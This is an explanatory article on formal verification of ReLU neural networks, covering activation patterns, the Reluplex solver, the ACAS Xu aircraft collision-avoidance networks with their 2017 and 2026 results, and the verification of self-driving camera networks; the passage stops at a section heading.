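# Why deep rectifier networks are hard to verify, and what verification is needed for

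## What a rectifier network is and what it means to verify one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. A rectifier network repeatedly computes weighted sums and passes each one through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Verifying such a network means proving that no input in a stated set leads to a forbidden output. The set is usually infinite. It might contain every position from which another aircraft can approach, or every image that differs imperceptibly from a given photograph.

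Computer scientists have long proved comparable facts about circuits, programs and communication protocols. This work is called formal verification, and researchers applied it to neural networks only later. Nobody writes a network line by line, so a reviewer has no commented code to read. But a network is still a precise sequence of arithmetic steps, and Bollig (2026) argues in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that it can therefore, in principle, be verified as a program can.

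### Layers, activation patterns and linear regions

Write x for the list of input numbers and set h₀ = x. A network with k hidden layers computes

hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k, and then y = Vhₖ + c.

Each Wᵢ is a table of weights, each bᵢ is a list of constants called biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. V and c are the weights and biases of the last step, which has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative. In a small example from Bollig, the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) computes the larger of x₁ and x₂. The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first term adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger.

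A ReLU is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive when its output is zero. The list saying which ReLUs are active for a given input is that input's activation pattern. The pattern matters because it removes the only nonlinear step. An active ReLU passes its sum on unchanged and an inactive one contributes nothing, so under any one pattern the whole network collapses into a single linear formula plus a constant. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as the set of inputs that share a pattern. Such a region has flat sides, because the statement "this ReLU is active" is itself a linear inequality once the states of the earlier ReLUs are known. (Some authors merge neighbouring regions when the network happens to compute the same formula on both. The difference rarely matters for verification.)

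Each ReLU has two states, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. A network with 10 ReLUs has up to 1,024 combinations, and one with 300, which is small for image recognition, has up to about 2×10⁹⁰.

Most of those patterns never occur. Each pattern is a set of conditions on the input, and these conditions often contradict one another, particularly when the network has few inputs. An upper bound proved by Serra and colleagues gives at most about 2×10³⁸ regions for a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six equal layers. The typical number may be far smaller. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights and estimated that the average number of patterns is at most Nᵈ/d! for a network with N ReLUs and d inputs, which is about 2×10¹⁰ for this network. They also counted regions on two-dimensional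 slices through the input space of networks learning to read handwritten digits, and the count changed little during training.

This estimate is of limited help to a verifier because it is an average, and a proof has to hold for one particular network. It also depends on the number of inputs being small. When a network has more inputs than ReLUs, as a small image classifier can, the bound of Hanin and Rolnick goes back to 2ⁿ. A verifier also has to rule out the patterns that don't occur, because it isn't given a list of those that do.

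### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network f, a set C of allowed inputs and a condition P on the outputs. Verifying the network means proving that P holds for f(x) for every x in C. A counterexample is an input in C whose output violates P.

Verifiers check a property by looking for a counterexample. They write down the conditions a counterexample must meet, which are that x lies in C, y is what the network computes from x, and y breaks P. A solver then searches for values that meet all these conditions. It returns "sat", for satisfiable, if it finds a counterexample, which means the property is false, and "unsat" if it establishes that there are none, which proves the property. These labels are used throughout the field and are easy to read backwards. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for writing queries, calls a query satisfiable if a satisfying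 input exists and unsatisfiable otherwise, and the result tables of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) use the same labels.

Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the counterexample. An "unsat" answer is harder to support because it is a claim about infinitely many inputs. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that it requires a proof that no counterexample can exist, so even an extensive search that finds none is not enough.

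What should P be? For a controller, engineers can often write the condition down from knowledge of the machine. For an image classifier they cannot. Bollig remarks that anyone able to state mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network. Researchers therefore turned to a weaker property that makes sense for any classifier. Local robustness requires every input within a distance δ of one given input x₀ to get the same label as x₀:

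for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀).

Here N(x) is the label the network assigns to x, and ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change to any single input number, such as the brightness of one pixel. A counterexample is an input near x₀ with a different label from x₀.

Local robustness has limits, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. A proof at x₀ covers only the neighbourhood of x₀. Someone also has to choose δ, and a sensible value deep inside one class is too strict near the border between two. The paper also considers a global version, which requires any two inputs in a region that are within δ of each other to get similar scores for every label. Checking this version requires two copies of the network in one query, and the larger input region leaves more ReLUs undecided. Their tool could check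 local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but the global property only for networks with a few dozen. Most later work has used the local version. A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the label at x₀ is correct.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Completeness matters because a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. For safety uses, however, soundness matters more.

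In principle, a complete method exists for ReLU networks when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the condition. The method divides the query in two, assuming that a chosen ReLU is active in one half and inactive in the other. These divisions, called case splits, continue until every ReLU has a fixed state. Each remaining sub-problem contains only linear constraints, so standard linear programming can solve it quickly. A solution to any sub-problem is a counterexample, and if none has a solution, the original query is unsatisfiable.

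This method can require solving up to 2ⁿ sub-problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the naive version reaches this worst case in practice and works only for very small networks. The verification problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. Practical verifiers save work by quickly computing bounds on each weighted sum, which often show that a ReLU keeps one state throughout the input set. Only unstable neurons, which are active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, may need a split.

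### A network with two ReLUs, solved by hand

Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,

and the property y − x ≤ 0.25. Katz and colleagues use a network of the same kind, with one input, two ReLUs and an output equal to its input, as the running example in their Reluplex paper. Call the two ReLUs u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x). Both are unstable, since x and −x can each be positive or negative on this interval. On paper there are four activation patterns:

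| u | v | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 < x ≤ 1 | y = x |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x < 0 | y = −(−x) = x |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 only | y = 0 |
| active | active | none, since x and −x cannot both be positive | – |

A counterexample would be an x between −1 and 1 with y − x > 0.25. Split on the sign of x.

Suppose x ≥ 0. Then u = x, and v = 0 because −x is at most zero. Hence y = x and y − x = 0, which is not greater than 0.25, so this half contains no counterexample.

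Suppose x ≤ 0. Then u = 0 and v = −x, so y = 0 − (−x) = x. Again y − x = 0, so this half contains no counterexample.

The two halves cover the whole interval, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Two ReLUs give four patterns, but one split was enough because fixing the state of u also fixed the state of v. Good verifiers rely heavily on such implications.

If the property had been y ≤ 0.5, the solver would have found a counterexample immediately in the half with x ≥ 0. At x = 0.75 the output is 0.75, so the solver would return "sat" with that input.

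### Why testing does not replace proof

Developers normally judge a network by running it on examples held back from training. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A test set can't cover every allowed input, because there are either infinitely many or far too many to test. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

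One could reply that nobody tests every input to a bridge or a sorting program either, and that a well-behaved function should not do anything strange between two test points. Sometimes that is right. But ReLU networks can change their formula abruptly, and a small example shows how little warning there may be. Bollig describes a network with the same layout as the one that computes a maximum, but with untidy weights:

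y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the network outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which looks like a decent approximation of the larger input. Suppose the specification requires an error of at most 0.1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The network meets this requirement at (3, 2) and (4, 9), but at (10, 0) it outputs 10.853, an error of 0.853.

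The violation comes from the ReLU with the sum −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂. It becomes inactive when x₂ is less than about one eleventh of x₁, and inside that wedge the other terms no longer balance. The inputs that break the specification fill just under 4 percent of the square, so twenty random test points would miss all of them nearly half the time. A case split on that one ReLU exposes the failure at once. A careful engineer could also have found it by plotting the two inputs, but several hundred inputs can't be plotted this way, and the bad region can be a vanishingly small share of the whole.

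Tiny changes to almost any image can make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and found a tiny one for every sample they tried. These altered images are now called adversarial examples. One of their digit classifiers had a test error of only 1.64 percent but misclassified every slightly distorted image. Random sampling around an image rarely finds adversarial examples, which explains how networks could pass ordinary tests despite having so many of them.

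Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why small input changes can alter a network's output in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a weighted sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by εmn. With 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the sum grows by 10. ReLU networks are nearly linear over short distances, which is partly why they are easy to train, so the same method works on them. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, then moves each input number by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed a label.

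For handwritten digits, the step was much larger, a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves the digits readable. A network of maxout units, which are related to ReLUs and output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training a larger version of the network on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent in two trials. Random noise mostly cancels out in a weighted sum, so it is a poor substitute for the worst case in both training and testing.

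Classifiers are still vulnerable to attack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust listed classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gets 93.6 percent of ordinary images right and 75.28 percent under attack, compared with 99.5 percent of ordinary images for the best classifier trained without regard to attacks. The figure under attack is a test result that counts the images on which one standard suite of attacks failed, and a stronger attack could only lower it. For any single image, only a proof of local robustness can rule out every attack within the stated distance.

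### The verifiers of 2010 to 2012

The first attempts at such proofs came before adversarial examples were known. Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski, who proposed a method for networks with one hidden layer in 2001. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) describe that work as a mathematical analysis and date automated verification from a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Pulina and Tacchella are two of the survey's four authors, but the distinction is fair because their program searched for a counterexample automatically.

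Their networks used smooth activation functions, which a solver for linear constraints cannot handle directly. The program therefore replaced the network with a coarser model that allowed every output the real network could produce, and some others. The method was sound because if the coarse model stayed within the safe range, so did the network. If the coarse model produced an unsafe output, the program ran the real network on the same input to check whether the counterexample was genuine. Often it came only from the coarseness of the model, and then the program refined the model and tried again.

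The test case was a network that predicted the position of the tip of a six-jointed robot arm. According to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), the network had three hidden units and was trained on 141 examples. The same commentary expresses reservations about the property, which required only that the output stay within given bounds. An engineer could guarantee this by clipping the output at those bounds. Pulina and Tacchella later studied more demanding properties, including a local one similar to local robustness, and Pulina and Tacchella (2012) extensively compared general-purpose solvers on such problems.

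Network size still limited these tools. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the tools could handle only a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 nodes. Twenty ReLUs have at most about a million activation patterns, few enough for a computer to go through one at a time. The networks that Katz and colleagues wanted to check had 300 ReLUs each and were intended for use on aircraft.

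## Aircraft collision avoidance: the ACAS Xu networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid collisions with other aircraft. Its intended successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, known as the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. Engineers considered neural networks only because the original design took up too much memory.

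### A table too large for the aircraft

The original design is a lookup table that holds a score for every advisory in every situation. To compute the scores, its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends on the present one, the chosen action and chance. They then solved the model with dynamic programming, a standard method. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

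Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million such situations. With five scores for each, the table holds 600 million numbers and needs more than 2 GB. The designers had already shrunk it by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes, by dropping grid points where the scores varied smoothly.

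A modern computer can easily store 2 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The designers therefore wanted the system to run on older equipment, for which they judged anything below 120 MB small enough. Exploiting symmetries in the table did not save enough space. Decision trees, which reach an answer by comparing inputs with a series of thresholds, fitted into 100 MB, but their advisory differed from the table's in more than 6 percent of situations.

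A neural network can replace the table by computing the five scores from the situation. The best and second-best scores are often so close that even a small error swaps them, so Julian and colleagues penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. Where the table's advisory was a turn, a network trained without this heavier penalty gave the same advisory only 72–74 percent of the time. The penalty raised this to 90–94 percent.

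Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters with noisy sensors. Despite the remaining disagreements, the network on average did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. They attribute the improvement to the network's scores varying smoothly, whereas the table's jump from one grid point to the next.

One large network took too long to run, so the designers divided the work among 45 small ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total, and five outputs. Each has 13,305 weights and biases. All 45 together have about 600,000, a thousandth of the numbers in the table, and take up less than 3 MB.

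This saving created a new problem for certification. A program can check every entry in a finite table, but a network also computes scores for the points between the grid points, and its training doesn't guarantee sensible values there. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot prove that a network has no faulty outputs. Even if all 1.5 million had gone well, this would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one encounter in 500,000 goes wrong, and only for the kinds of encounter that the simulator generates.

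### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex for these networks. It extends simplex, the standard method for solving linear constraints, and its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex".

The simplex method looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations while keeping every variable between a lower and an upper bound. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may violate some of the bounds, and corrects these violations one at a time. At each step, some variables are free to move and the equations determine the rest. If a free variable is out of bounds, the method moves it within them and recomputes the determined variables. If a determined variable is out of bounds, the method swaps its role with that of a free variable that has room to move. If no free variable has room, no values satisfy both the equations and the bounds.

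A ReLU doesn't fit into this scheme because its output is not a linear function of its input. Reluplex therefore represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input (a weighted sum) and one for its output. The input variable appears in the equations for the previous layer, and the output variable appears in those for the next layer. The search may temporarily treat the two as unrelated. Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex looks for a ReLU whose output variable differs from max(0, input variable) and changes one of the two to make them agree. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case Reluplex repairs the bounds and checks the ReLUs again.

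For example, suppose we want to check whether the network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), gives an output between 0.5 and 1 for some x between 0 and 1. If the two ReLUs are called u and v, the linear equations are u-in = x, v-in = −x and y = u-out − v-out. All values start at zero.

| Step | x | u-in | u-out | v-in | v-out | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
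| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u-out differs from max(0, u-in) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u-in differs from x |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | v-in differs from −x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The search ends with x = 0.5 and the answer "sat". It needed no case split because it never fixed either ReLU as active or inactive in advance.

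Such repairs can also loop indefinitely. Reluplex therefore makes a case split on any ReLU it has repaired five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Splitting guarantees that the search eventually ends, and delaying it means that Reluplex splits only on ReLUs that need repeated repair.

Reluplex also avoids many case splits by tightening bounds. Suppose a ReLU receives the sum 2a − 3b + 0.5, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 1 and 2. The sum is at most −0.5, when a and b are both 1. The ReLU is therefore always inactive, and Reluplex can fix its state without a split. Each split narrows the bounds further. For example, assuming that a ReLU is inactive sets its output to zero in all later sums. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to fix the states of all the others.

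Reluplex also identifies which split caused a contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and finds that the fifth made the current case impossible, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once without trying their alternatives. The worst case remains, since the same paper proves the problem NP-complete, but these techniques made the ACAS Xu networks manageable.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers. They chose two of the 45 networks and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of the queries, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer problems, solved three. Gurobi took about a second when it could avoid case splits and ran out of time whenever it needed them. Reluplex solved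 all eight, seven of them in less than ten seconds each and the other in 93 seconds. However, all eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exist.

The main experiment tested whether Reluplex could prove ten properties that describe sensible behaviour in particular situations. In these networks, the best advisory has the lowest score. The times and splits below are totals over all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

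| | Situation and required output | Networks tested | Result in 2017 | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 | counterexample on 35, proved on 1 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 | 52,080 |
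| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: not clear of conflict | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 seconds: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
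| 8 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 seconds, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Each description sets exact limits on the inputs. For property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. It flies in almost exactly the opposite direction at 960 feet per second or more, and the system's own aircraft flies at 980 or more. For property 7, the inputs cover every distance up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) and every angle and speed the system is designed to handle. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout partly to the size of this input set.

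Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing time, excluding the time spent on the five that timed out. Property 1 required the most splits, averaging about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. The deepest search, for property 8, reached a depth of 69 splits, far short of 300.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues examined the failures and judged them acceptable. The designers had given the system a strong tendency to repeat its previous advisory, so that it would not keep switching. If that advisory was a turn, the network can keep giving "clear of conflict" a bad score even when the intruder is far away. On this reading, property 2 poorly described what the designers wanted. That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers reached it only after seeing the result, and a certification authority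 would want the properties settled beforehand.

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real fault in the network, whose advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network. They chose five arbitrary inputs and tried five values of the distance δ between 0.01 and 0.1.

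| Input | Largest δ proved | Smallest δ with a counterexample | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 7,400 |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 1,452 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 |
| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 20,462 |

The time rose steeply with δ. For input 5, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. The counterexamples near inputs 1 and 4 are not necessarily faults, since both inputs may lie close to a border between two advisories.

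### The same queries in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers now check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, each settled all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on most of them. It took 2.24 seconds on property 9, compared with more than 27 hours for Reluplex, and 2.03 seconds on property 10, compared with five and a half hours. Some of this gain comes from hardware, since the three verifiers run on graphics processors and Reluplex did not, but the speed-up of more than 40,000 times on property 9 is far more than nine years of faster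 chips would explain.

Many of the queries are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then computes bounds without any case splits. It settled 92 of the 186 queries.

The new results also fill gaps left in 2017:

- Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time.
- Property 7 is false. The network can output a strong turn even though the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. Reluplex had timed out on this query, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.
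- Properties 3 and 4 fail on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. These networks handle situations in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose their vertical separation, so it is reasonable for them not to call for a turn.

Reluplex and the competition's verifiers give different results for one of the 36 networks on which Reluplex checked property 2. The competition's verifiers find counterexamples on 34 and prove the property on two, whereas Reluplex reported 35 counterexamples and one proof. Several verifiers proved the property on both networks, which suggests that Reluplex's 2017 result is wrong. The cause could be rounding, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, or a slight difference in how the two teams wrote the property.

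### What a proof about one advisory leaves out

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a single network and specifies which advisory it should give in a certain situation. But the purpose of ACAS Xu is to keep aircraft apart, and that depends on how the aircraft moves after each advisory and on what the networks output in the following seconds.

The limits in property 3 show how wide this gap can be. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. If both are at the same altitude, a network can satisfy property 3 and still give its advisory far too late to help. Property 5 is even stranger because it concerns an intruder between 250 and 400 feet away at the same altitude, and aviation safety analysts already count anything closer than 500 feet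 at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision.

These properties are still worth proving. A network that failed property 3 would have a serious defect, and a turn is the right advisory at that moment even if it comes too late. But safety requires a closed-loop property, meaning one that covers the networks together with the aircraft they steer, over many time steps. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining Reluplex with earlier lookup-table work that had searched for regions where no collision can occur.

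A closed-loop proof is much harder because it involves a long chain of network runs. ACAS Xu becomes active when the intruder comes within 60,760 feet. At the highest speeds the designers allowed for, two aircraft flying directly at each other cover that distance in about 25 seconds, and slower encounters take minutes. The system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory determines which network runs next. A verifier that treated the whole encounter as one query would have to handle at least 25 copies of a 300-ReLU network, linked by equations of motion.

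Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this by changing the problem. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to the network, and searched backwards from collisions instead of forwards from the start of an encounter.

Rounding makes the set of possible network inputs finite, so the verifier can just run the network on each of them. It needs no case splits or bounds on ReLUs, and the size of the network hardly matters. However, each additional input multiplies the number of grid points, so the approach works for a controller with five inputs but is infeasible for one that reads camera images. Searching backwards helps because collisions are a small part of all possible situations.

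The search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all the situations that count as a collision into small cells. Here a collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. For each cell, consider each of the five advisories that could have come last.
2. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant within each second, so the equations of motion are linear and this step is exact.
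3. For each rounded state in that earlier set, run the networks to see whether they would really have issued the advisory in question. Discard the states for which they would not.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If one of them lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where an encounter can begin, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If no states remain for any cell, the rounded system is safe.

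A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore made the grid finer whenever the search found a collision, and checked whether the aircraft would also collide using the original networks without rounding. They proved that continuing this refinement ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

The original system produced collisions even under conditions that favoured the networks: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran write that the real system would have to cope with sensor noise, slow responses and unpredictable intruders, but should at least be safe without them.

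Julian and colleagues had found that the networks made the system safer in simulation. This is consistent with Bak and Tran's result, because a simulation estimates how often things go wrong in typical encounters, while Bak and Tran searched for any encounter that goes wrong, however unusual. Their result shows that a system can satisfy most of the properties in the standard set and still steer an aircraft into a collision. It doesn't show how common such failures are or whether the lookup table has the same flaw.

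Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe under stricter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft. The proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. Checking once per second can miss collisions but does not produce false ones, so the collisions they found remain valid.

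Nothing in this literature indicates that a network version of ACAS Xu has entered service. ACAS Xu itself flew in 2014 on Ikhana, an unmanned NASA aircraft, two years before engineers published the idea of replacing its table with a network. Katz and colleagues called the 45 networks an early prototype in 2017, and in 2022 Bak and Tran still described them as a proposal for a system under development.

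## Self-driving cars: steering, traffic signs and obstacle detection

In 2017 Katz and colleagues cited both cars and aircraft as reasons to verify neural networks, but cars pose a different problem. An ACAS Xu aircraft network receives five numbers with a physical meaning, so an engineer can state when it should advise a turn. A network that drives from a camera receives thousands of brightness values, none of which means anything on its own.

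### Nvidia's steering network

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential early system, a network that engineers at the chip maker Nvidia trained to steer a car using one camera. A much smaller network had already steered a car on public roads in 1989, but Nvidia had far more data and computing power.

Nvidia collected training data by having people drive ordinary roads with three cameras behind the windscreen while a computer recorded their steering. By the end of March 2016 it had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. The engineers kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and added extra images of bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Good drivers rarely drift, so these recordings alone would not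 teach a network to recover from a mistake. To provide examples of recovery, the engineers shifted and rotated some images to look as if the car had drifted, and paired each one with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

The network has nine layers. One normalises the image, five are convolutional (they apply the same small filters across the whole image), and three are fully connected, like the layers of the ACAS Xu networks. Together they have about 250,000 adjustable numbers. The output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so an output of zero means driving straight.

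The engineers tested the network on recorded video before trying it on the road. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, they counted an intervention and charged six seconds for it:

autonomy = 1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / (total seconds).

On a typical road trip near Nvidia's office in Holmdel, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also drove ten miles of a multi-lane highway without an intervention. If each real takeover lasts six seconds, 98 percent would mean one takeover every five minutes on average. Bojarski and colleagues called for better robustness and for methods to verify it, and did not claim that the network was safe.

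Four years later the system, now named PilotNet, averaged about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*). It still used a single camera, without radar, laser sensors or maps, but now produced a path for a separate control system to follow. The team expected it to improve safety as one of several redundant systems.

They also describe a demonstration in Las Vegas, for which they trained the network on the course during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the track changed. Retraining on the spot fixed both problems. An earlier robot from the same line of research tended to drive towards the sun when it was low in the sky.

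More test driving can expose such failures, but no practical amount can rule them out. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, on a highway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, it would take about 6.6 billion km of test driving to show statistically that an automated car does better.

Developers of driving systems have moved from hand-written modules towards learned ones. The current form of this trend is the end-to-end network, which turns camera pixels directly into a driving command, as Nvidia's did. Some newer designs train all the parts together but keep intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. Training the whole system together appeals to developers because errors no longer build up between separately trained modules. But it also makes verification harder, because there are fewer points inside the system where anyone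 can say what the right value would be.

### No formula for a pedestrian

"Brake if a pedestrian is ahead" is a clear instruction to a human driver, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Simpler rules have the same problem. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a safety requirement that the controller must always predict a right turn if the image indicates one. The required output is easy to formalise, but the condition depends on what the image shows, which is what the network was trained to work out.

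Researchers avoid this problem by starting from an image whose content they know and describing a set of variations that should not change the answer. A proof's usefulness then depends on which variations it covers. The 2026 verification competition included several benchmarks of this kind, most of them about roads. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

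| Benchmark | Numbers free to vary | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom (small camera movements) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
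| Adaptive cruise control | not published | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

Local robustness is usually defined by comparing labels, but a steering network outputs a number. Katz and colleagues proposed a definition that also works for numbers, in which no output may change by ε or more when the input changes by at most δ. They applied it to an ACAS Xu network with δ = 0.018. At one of five test points, the property failed for ε = 0.01 and 0.02 but held for ε = 0.03, and proving that it held took more than ten hours on one machine. For a car, ε should reflect how far the steering can be off before the car leaves its lane.

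### Changing the pixels

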